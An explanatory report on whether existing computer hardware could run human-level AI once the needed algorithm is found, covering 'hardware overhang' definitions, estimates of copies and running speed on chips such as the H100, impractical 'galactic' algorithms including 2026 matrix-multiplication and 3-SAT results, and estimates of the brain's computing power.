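# Whether existing hardware could run intelligent machines after an algorithmic breakthrough

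## What does it mean to ask whether the hardware is ready?

An intelligent machine needs a computer and an algorithm, which is a list of steps exact enough for the computer to follow. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades over which of the two they lack. In *Basic Questions*, written for lay readers, McCarthy, one of the field's founders, reported that some people thought much faster computers were necessary. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to" program them. If he was right, one discovery could make intelligent machines out of computers that people already own; otherwise, using the discovery would require better computers.

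Forecasters care about this question partly because the answer affects when they expect intelligent machines. Chip performance followed a fairly steady trend for decades, but nobody can plot a trend for insight, so some researchers have made predictions from the hardware alone. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out an argument of this kind, versions of which several AI researchers had made. It holds that hardware will provide cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within a few decades, that somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean anyone knows how to program it.

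Hardware also affects how suddenly human-level machines arrive. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the talk he gave with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) argues that if hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level machine as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. That machine will take up nearly all their computing power, leaving little for a second copy, and the supply of chips will limit further growth. If software is the bottleneck, computers will pass the necessary speed and keep improving for years before anyone knows how to write the program. Once someone does, the existing hardware will be able to run many copies immediately, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg concludes that people who expect human-level machines late because they are pessimistic about software should also expect them to arrive abruptly.

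That conclusion depends on how much computing power the late algorithm needs. If it needs every chip in the world, there is no surplus, even after twenty extra years of chip-making.

### Amounts and speeds

Engineers measure the work of AI computers in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP is the amount of computing done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. The quantities in this subject differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

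AI researchers also use the loose term "compute". The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it as both the specialised chips and the quantity of operations they perform. Below, it means computing power, or the amount of computing done.

An algorithm that learns has two compute requirements. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use, once, to produce the finished system. Running compute, which many writers call inference compute, is the FLOP/s needed to operate one copy of that system at a stated speed. By definition, a human-level machine does the intellectual work of a capable person at about the speed of a person.

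A shortage of chips affects training and running differently. If training takes 10^26 FLOP, ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish in about 290 days. A thousand would in principle finish in about eight years. More time can therefore make up for fewer chips in training, up to a point, but not in running, because a machine on a computer with a tenth of the necessary speed would take ten days to do a day's work.

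### Running one copy, running many, and training the system

The question "Is the hardware ready?" could be about whether any existing computer could run a single copy of the system, whether there are enough computers to run a great many copies, or whether anyone could train the system in the first place. These questions may have different answers.

One copy of an intelligent machine can run if some existing computer supplies what its algorithm requires. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that speed up AI research, uses C_phys for the effective compute that the available infrastructure supports and C_req for the compute required for a system of a given capability. Chip factories raise C_phys, but better algorithms lower C_req, so a breakthrough can make old hardware sufficient.

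This makes it hard to say flatly that the hardware is, or is not, sufficient. In a short forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) dismissed the idea of "sufficient hardware for human-level AI" as useless. The reason appears in the discussion under the post. With arbitrarily good methods, people could train a human-level system on very little hardware, so a claim about hardware has no content until somebody specifies how good the algorithms are. One reader replied that we can still ask how likely it is that researchers are one or a few findable insights away from building such a system on a far smaller budget than today's largest training runs. Both points seem right. A claim about whether the hardware is sufficient should therefore specify an algorithm, or at least a range of algorithms with a probability for each.

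Hardware that can easily run a system may still be unable to train it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and could run it on about eight. When the gap is that wide, anyone who can train a system already has enough chips to run many copies of it. The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) calculated how many copies the training cluster could run for a version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The cluster had about 24,000 chips. Each chip could produce about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and a copy working at a useful pace needed about 40, so the cluster could run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies. The post then assumes that a human-level model would have a similar ratio of training hardware to running hardware. That is a large assumption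 for a new algorithm, and the post acknowledges that a change of paradigm might shrink both the training clusters and the surplus of computing power they create.

An algorithm could also be cheap to train but expensive to run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers systems that become more capable by doing more computing on each task after training. The extra computing reduces the number of copies a developer can serve on the day a model is ready. It might even lead to a period when human-level systems exist but cost more than people who could do the same work, and the first of these systems might also be slower than people.

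The gap between training and running also affects who gets the system. As a reply on the AI Impacts blog points out, nobody might have a capability until one training run produces it, and then anyone with the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, could run many copies.

### The disputed term "hardware overhang"

"Hardware overhang" is the usual name for a surplus of computers that exists before the AI software to run on them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by a research group that studies AI forecasting, applies the term to cases in which the world already has "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems" when somebody develops the software. If the owners use that hardware for AI, there will probably be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. The page also describes the alternative, in which somebody develops the software before the hardware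 to run it has become cheap. The first powerful system is then very expensive to build, and such systems stay rare.

The definition puts no number on "many". It also assumes that the software has already been trained, since software that learns is not finished until then. But it matches the older usage. Sandberg wrote in 2010 of a "hardware overhang" that would let people run many copies immediately. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a "computing overhang" in the same sense. In their scenario, the algorithms are very hard to find, computing power keeps doubling in the meantime, and once the software exists, it spreads by copying until AIs outnumber people.

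A newer meaning grew out of the debate on pausing AI development. Stein-Perlman asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought it best to avoid the term or define it at each use, but his best candidate for a standard definition was that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". *Cruxes for overhang* adopts much the same meaning and suggests measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If a law capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP while laboratories had the chips and money for 10^28, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

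That doesn't involve a breakthrough, since the laboratories would use methods they already have and lack only permission. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause agreed between two rival countries, explains the mechanism without relying on the word. Installed compute keeps growing while development is stopped, so a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a one-year pause would end with four times the compute it began with.

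Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* uses the term for cases where enough compute is available but the algorithms are suboptimal, and adds that this matters if a system is expensive to build and cheaper to run. Some writers call the same situation an "algorithmic overhang", presumably because the algorithms limit progress. Either name is defensible, but a reader who sees both will take them for opposites.

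The same confusion appears in prominent statements. In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested that if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) came soon, progress after it would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang". The phrase could refer to spare hardware for running copies of an AI or to unused room for bigger training runs. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, one reader wondered whether Altman had instead meant how much more intelligence a better design could get out of the compute that produced the first AGI.

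This report uses "hardware overhang" as AI Impacts does, to mean that by the time someone develops the software for a powerful AI system, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it. Room to scale up the largest training run is a separate concept and should have a different name.

### Counting the copies

Whether there is an overhang comes down to a division:

copies = usable FLOP/s in existence ÷ FLOP/s per copy

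Suppose a world has a million usable chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^21 FLOP/s. Someone there discovers an algorithm for a human-level machine. The discovery could be any of the following.

| Invented algorithm | FLOP/s per copy | Chips per copy | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10^14 | one tenth | 10 million |
| Middling | 2.5 × 10^20 | 250,000 | 4 |
| Costly | 10^23 | 100 million | none |

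All three do the same work and might be equally brilliant science. The one that needs the least computing power would add the equivalent of ten million workers as fast as the owners of the chips could install it. The owners might prefer fewer, faster machines. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time it arrives to run AIs at far more than human speed. The same chips could in principle run 100,000 copies, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. This works only if the algorithm can run faster on more chips, which is not true of every algorithm.

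With the middling algorithm, the first systems would be rare and expensive, which is the alternative AI Impacts describes. Using a quarter of a million chips to do one person's job would be a major scientific achievement, but it would be uneconomical. Requiring that a system be affordable is a stricter test than requiring that it exist, and some forecasters include cost in their definitions. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), for instance, counts hardware as human-level only when it matches the brain's computations and costs no more to run than a brain.

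With the more demanding algorithm, existing hardware could not run even one human-level machine. If the discoverers could join every chip into one computer, they would have a single system working at a hundredth of human speed, which might still be enough to show that the idea was sound. Running one copy at full human speed would take a hundred times as much hardware. If the stock of hardware doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little under seven years. A second discovery that cut the algorithm's computing needs a hundredfold would let existing hardware run that copy immediately.

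In practice, both numbers in the division need careful estimation. Much of the existing hardware is unavailable because it is doing work that its owners will not give up. Shiller (2026) faces this problem in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and general intelligence. One of his two methods projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes that some percentage goes to such systems, and converts the result into a number of individuals. That percentage is a guess about what people will want, which can't be determined by studying chips.

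Shiller also points out that individuals are hard to count. One model on one cluster might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he counts them from the user's perspective, as a hundred individuals. In the division above, a copy means the amount of computation needed to do one person's thinking at one person's pace, whether or not several copies share a chip or a stored file.

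The speed on a chip's data sheet is also an unreliable numerator. A chip that spends half its time waiting for data from memory delivers at most half its rated FLOP/s, and how long it waits depends largely on the algorithm.

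## Which properties of an algorithm decide what machine can run it?

Two programs can do the same number of operations and still differ a hundredfold in speed on the same chip. Whether a machine can run an algorithm depends on the number of operations, how much memory the data takes up, how many bytes move between memory and processor, which steps must happen in order, how much data the chips must exchange, and how precise the numbers must be.

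Memory capacity nearly settles whether a machine can run an algorithm. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of fast memory beside its processor. If the algorithm's data take up more than that, the owner must spread them over several chips or keep some in slower storage and fetch them at each use. The program eventually finishes with slower storage, but a solid-state drive that delivers 7 GB a second is nearly 500 times slower than the H100's own memory.

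That memory has a bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second. Since the chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s, it can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and an algorithm that does fewer than 300 operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle. Multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) takes far more than 300 operations per byte, because each number is used in thousands of products. Adding up a long list of numbers takes far fewer, with only one operation per number.

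Some steps in an algorithm can't start until others finish. A program that predicts a planet's orbit by small jumps in time needs each position before it can calculate the next. If it makes a million jumps and each takes a microsecond, it will run for a second however many chips it has.

When one program is split across several chips, the chips must also exchange results. Nvidia rates the links between H100s in one server at 900 GB a second, about a quarter of the speed of the chips' memory, and links between servers are usually much slower. Separate copies of a program exchange little data, but the parts of a single copy may have to exchange results thousands of times a second. Chips scattered across many buildings are therefore much better suited to running many small systems than one large one.

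Precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits and often with 8 or fewer, while many physics simulations need 64. At 64 bits, an H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, and each number uses four times as much memory and bandwidth. If the missing algorithm for intelligence needed 64-bit numbers, the world's AI chips would provide less than a tenth of their usual rated computing power.

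### A lower bound on running time

Three of these demands give a simple bound:

running time ≥ the largest of
- operations ÷ peak FLOP/s
- bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth
- sequential steps × time per step

The bound uses the largest of the three terms because a well-written program can overlap them, for instance by fetching the next data while it processes the current data. A program that couldn't overlap them would take the sum, which is at most three times the largest. The bound is therefore a fair estimate for a machine that reaches its rated speeds, though real programs often fall short of them.

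The other demands fit into the same formula. Precision affects both the peak speed and the number of bytes. The amount of memory the algorithm needs determines which memory's bandwidth belongs in the second term. Communication between chips adds another term, which is the number of bytes exchanged divided by the link bandwidth. The formula holds for any program, including a brain simulation, where memory traffic might matter more than arithmetic.

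### A language model on one chip

A dense language model uses all of its parameters, or weights, for every token. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 70 GB and just fits in an H100's memory.

For each token, the chip does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP/s this takes 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic would allow about 7,000 tokens a second. But the chip must read all 70 GB of parameters from memory, which takes 70 ÷ 3,350 of a second, or about 21 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, and the chip uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Doubling the FLOP/s wouldn't help this user. Storing the parameters at 4 bits would halve the amount of data to read and nearly double the speed.

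In the ordinary method, each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't work on several tokens of the same answer at once. But it can serve several users at once by using each parameter it fetches for everyone's next token before fetching another. Reading the parameters still takes 21 milliseconds for the whole group, and each user adds 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic.

| Users served at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic in use |
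|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.7% |
| 15 | 48 | 720 | 10% |
| 150 | 48 | 7,100 | nearly all |
| 600 | 12 | 7,100 | all |

Up to about 150 users, each extra user adds almost no time. Beyond that, the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit, and everyone's answers slow down. Reading a long prompt is more like serving many users at once, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start and the chip can process them together.

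The table leaves out the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for every earlier token in a conversation to avoid repeating work. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the cache takes up about 0.16 MB per token at 8 bits. The 10 GB left free on the H100 would hold the cache for about 60,000 tokens, or only 400 for each of 150 users. Adding chips would make room for more, but each user's cache must be read separately, while one reading of the parameters serves many users. Once a conversation passes about 2,900 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic, and serving more users can't close the gap completely.

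FLOP/s is therefore a poor way to rank chips for running language models. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. It could give the single user 69 tokens a second instead of 48, with seven times as much room for caches. A ranking by FLOP/s would rank the two chips equally. The research group Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 that measures more than FLOP/s.

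Splitting a model across more chips makes one copy faster, up to a limit. If eight H100s each hold an eighth of the model, each reads its share in 2.6 milliseconds, which alone would allow about 380 tokens a second. But the model has 80 layers that must run in order, and under the usual way of splitting it, the chips exchange results twice per layer. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the 160 exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds, and the speed drops to about 240 tokens a second. Eighty chips would reach about 540, and no number of chips could exceed 625. Owners who wanted a few very fast copies instead of many ordinary ones would face a limit of this kind, and its level would depend on the algorithm.

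A different design can also shift the burden from arithmetic to memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One with 700 billion parameters that used 70 billion at a time would do about as much arithmetic per token as the dense model, but it would need at least nine H100s just to hold its parameters.

### Growth rates and constant factors

Engineers work with the actual numbers for a particular task, while theorists more often describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, n. A running time is O(n^2) if it is at most some constant times n^2 once n is large enough. Leaving out the constant is convenient because it varies with the machine and the programmer, but the constant can be enormous.

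People have judged algorithms by how their running time grows with input size since at least 1965, when Jack Edmonds needed a way to say that his method for pairing up points in a network was better than trying every pairing. Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* that Edmonds called an algorithm "good" if a reasonable function of the input size limited its running time on every input, and that he gave n^4 for his own. Later theorists settled on calling an algorithm good if it runs in polynomial time, meaning some fixed power of n, and bad if it takes exponential time, such as 2^n. Recht objects that this standard also counts an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps as good.

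The computer scientist Alan Perlis made a similar complaint. According to Lipton's recollection of him in *polynomial vs exponential time* (2009), Perlis said that for any polynomial-time algorithm there is an exponential one he would rather run. For example, an exponential method that takes 2^(n/10) steps takes fewer steps than a polynomial one that takes n^4, for every n from 2 to about 335. At n = 100, the exponential method needs about a thousand steps and the polynomial method needs a hundred million.

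Edmonds's standard also covers every possible input, including ones that nobody meets in practice. He saw this danger himself and mentioned the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Mathematicians later constructed inputs on which common versions of the method take exponential time, but companies still use it because it is fast on the problems they have. A growth rate can therefore make an algorithm look much worse than it is, as well as much better.

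### Levin search and AIXI

In 1973 Leonid Levin described an algorithm, universal search, whose running time grows no faster than any other algorithm's on a huge class of problems, those where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. It runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever each one produces. Short programs get most of the running time, and each additional bit of length halves a program's share.

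Suppose some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps. Levin search gives that program about one step in every 2^L without having to identify it first, so it finds the answer after about 2^L × t steps. Since L doesn't change as the problem grows, 2^L is a constant factor, and big-O notation leaves it out.

For a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the factor is about 10^301. A million H100s running for a year could do about 3 × 10^28 operations. Even if the right program needed only one step, they would be guaranteed to find it only if it was shorter than 95 bits, or about twelve characters. Levin search also needs that quick check of the answer, and nobody has a quick check for whether a program is as intelligent as a person.

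AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. The agent acts, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. A program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. The agent then evaluates every possible sequence of future actions and responses up to a fixed horizon, and takes the action that leads to the highest weighted reward, assuming it will keep choosing actions this way.

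No computer of any size can run AIXI exactly, because the list of programs is infinite and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Even without that problem, the planning would be infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering 10^40 futures. Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each at most t steps per decision. A computer could run AIXItl in principle, but each decision takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, so Levin's factor appears again.

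AIXI is arguably an answer to the question of what an intelligent agent should compute, but it has not made any computer more useful in the quarter century since it was published. A breakthrough in understanding intelligence therefore may not make intelligence any easier to run on a computer.

### Galactic algorithms and matrix multiplication

Theorists call an algorithm "galactic" if its running time grows more slowly than its rivals' but it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The standard examples are the matrix multiplication algorithms with the lowest known growth rates, which matter here because neural networks spend most of their operations multiplying matrices.

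The ordinary method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to combine quarters of the matrices using seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to smaller quarters lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. People sometimes use Strassen's method, but it needs more additions, moves more data and loses some precision, which the exponent doesn't show.

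Later methods lowered the exponent further, but their constants are so large that nobody runs them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a method with a running time of n^(2.25+ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, along with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) lists it among that month's most important results in computer science. The following month, OpenAI proved that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that this disproves an old conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries.

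The best possible growth rate is now known, but finding an explicit algorithm took further work. OpenAI's first argument was non-constructive, meaning it proved that a suitable algorithm exists without supplying one. By the end of October, Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) had supplied an explicit algorithm, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) also gives one.

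The large matrices in a 70-billion-parameter model have about 8,000 rows. At that size, n^3 is about 860 times n^(9/4), so the new method saves operations only if its constant is less than about 860 times that of the ordinary method. In general, if its constant is C times larger, the new method saves operations only when n is greater than C^(4/3). If C is a million, n must be greater than 100 million, and a single matrix of that size, at one byte per entry, would fill the memory of 125,000 H100s.

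Even a practical version would not help the single user in the earlier example, because the chip serving that user spends its time reading parameters and would still have to read all of them.

### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

Also in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted one of the best-known conjectures about how long computers must take to solve a problem. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of rules about n on/off switches. Each rule involves at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is ...". The problem is whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. The obvious method tries all 2^n settings. Cleverer methods with guarantees are much faster, but until October they all took exponential time in the worst case.

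The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that this was unavoidable. It stated that for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the guarantee of OpenAI's algorithm, which refutes the hypothesis:

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

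Here m is the number of rules. The algorithm also counts the settings that satisfy them, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reaches the same conclusion by a different method. An internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16, without human input, in 14 million output tokens. Both results have proofs in Lean, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound.

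The fraction log log n / √log n, which multiplies n in the exponent, shrinks towards zero as n grows, and this rules out any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for both a hundred and a million switches, and 0.36 for 10^100. The O in front of it also hides a constant.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with an example small enough to check by hand. If a puzzle's switches fell into two groups, with no rule involving switches from both, a computer could count the good settings of each group and multiply the two counts. For 100 switches in two groups of 50, that means trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the method gradually changes the puzzle by adjusting a parameter T until it does.

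Three switches must satisfy two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", and five of the eight settings do. The puzzle doesn't split into independent parts because both rules use switch 2. If we replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3, the count of valid settings becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule uses only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into switches 1 and 2, which have three valid settings, and switch 3, which has one. The count is their product, 3. Because the count is linear in T, its value (3) and slope (−2) at T = 1 are enough to recover the original count of 5 at T = 0.

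For larger puzzles the line becomes a curve, and the computer needs more points on it, or more information about its shape at each point. The teams also can't be separated completely, so the computer must go through every combination of a few summaries of each team, such as how many of its switches are on. Smaller teams need more summaries, and fewer points on the curve mean more work at each point. OpenAI's construction keeps all this work well below 2^n if n is large enough.

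OpenAI's paper gives no value for C, the constant hidden by the O, so Dias and Lima first assumed various values and calculated how large a problem must be before the guarantee would beat trying every setting. The last column uses a better guarantee that applies when the number of rules is at most a fixed multiple of the number of switches.

| Hidden constant C | Switches needed, any puzzle | Switches needed, limited rules per switch |
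|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^32 | 55 |
| 3 | 10^126 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 10^556 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 10^3517 | 10^43 |

OpenAI's proof doesn't guarantee an advantage over trying everything on any puzzle industry has, even though plenty have more than the 8,000 switches in the last column. Dias and Lima traced the constant through the proof and got roughly 600,000 for random puzzles of the hardest kind, which have about 4.26 rules per switch. With that constant, the guarantee only applies to puzzles with more than 2^(5 × 10^11) switches. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, or 2^266.

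OpenAI's algorithm doesn't use its new method on puzzles of any realistic size. On small inputs, it simply tries every setting. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best guarantee does this for every input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, which includes any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory.

Anthropic's algorithm comes closer to being useful but is still far from it. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared its guarantee with those of the best earlier algorithms for counting solutions, on puzzles with one rule per switch. As published, the algorithm has a better guarantee than the earlier ones only above about 2^33858 rules. Majdoddin's improvements lower this threshold to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.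 Majdoddin notes that both companies' papers state plainly that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

Practical SAT solvers mostly use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Whenever a partial setting leads to a contradiction, the solver finds the cause and adds a rule that prevents it from recurring. CDCL can take exponential time on some puzzles, but the puzzles people need to solve usually have structure it can exploit. The new methods may not benefit from such structure. Dias and Lima considered a chain in which each rule connects one switch to the next. An ordinary program can count the solutions almost instantly, but they calculated that for a million switches, the method with the dial, in its simplest form, would need at least 2^80 steps. At one operation per step, that many steps would take 38 years on an H100.

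Fortnow rules out a practical later version, writing in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm "will never beat" CDCL, but he gives no argument for this. Majdoddin provides part of one by proving that a class of algorithms, including Anthropic's and all the known variations on it, can't gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches, however well the constants are tuned. A usable algorithm of this type would need a new kind of building block that the class excludes. Majdoddin has not ruled out that one exists, though he argues that finding it would not be enough. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class, but he estimates that even with improvements he could justify but not prove, it would gain nothing on problems with fewer than about 2^370,000 rules.

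## How much computing would an algorithm like the brain's need?

Forecasters can't count the operations in an algorithm that hasn't been found, so they start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If the brain does its intellectual work with a certain amount of computing, then some algorithm can do human-level intellectual work with no more than that amount.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to estimate the amount. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river. If a brick bridge already crosses the river, the builder can count its bricks and know that this many are enough, though a better design might need far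 fewer. The brain is more like a steel bridge. Neurons don't do floating-point operations, so no single number of operations per second (FLOP/s) is equivalent to a brain, just as no single number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. Carlsmith therefore looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do.

This bound assumes that a digital computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for thinking. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he warns that his FLOP/s figures alone aren't enough to identify a suitable machine. The bound applies only to the best possible algorithm or to the brain's own. Researchers might first find a less efficient one that needs more computing than the brain does.

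Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, describes two schools of thought on how the first good algorithm will compare with the brain. One holds that engineers should easily beat evolution at tasks like programming, which evolution never selected anyone for. The other holds that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to match. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, mostly rejects both. He thinks a small team could work out the tuning by trial and error, and that leaving out irrelevant jobs like smell would reduce the computing needed by perhaps a factor of two.

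Chess is evidence for the first school. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. The neural network in a superhuman chess program can have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. The human brain is therefore a very loose upper bound on the computing that chess needs. Christiano thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

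### Counting spikes

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to reproduce this signalling:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

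10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough for a very simple model, in which each arriving spike adds the strength of its synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron. The higher figure leaves room for complications. The model must also calculate whether each neuron fires, and Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. With 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s again. The top of the range would be enough for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this more detail than necessary.

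The brain also learns, and it uses signals other than spikes, including slow chemical signals and signals from cells that aren't neurons. Carlsmith argues that these processes probably don't add much to the total, since many of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, though he doesn't claim that they are unimportant. Learning is the less certain case, because a model of it might have to track what is happening at each synapse even when no spike arrives. If the model updated ten variables at each of 10^14 synapses a hundred times a second, with one FLOP per update, learning alone would need 10^17 FLOP/s.

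Some models of single neurons would push the total higher still. One group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a neuron, and using a network like that for every neuron in the brain might take 10^21 FLOP/s. But there may be other ways to imitate a neuron that need less computing.

The range may also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might not need to model each one. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts and could not redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons stronger than the reasons to think the range is too low. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

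An H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, but he notes that his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. His range of estimates also depends heavily on a low firing rate for neurons, and many earlier estimates assumed a higher one.

### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computing the job takes, and scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do it with 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares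 mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second. In 1998, Moravec's own figure was about 10^14.

But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it adapts to different light levels and anticipates where a moving object is going. Neural networks that predict the retina's output better than other models might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain would give between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on this estimate, because the networks may use much more arithmetic than the job requires.

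Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses he considers give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls his inputs "very made-up", but the resulting estimates still make it harder to believe that 10^17 FLOP/s is far too low.

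Eric Drexler reached a similar figure in 2019 by comparing narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that machines with about 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

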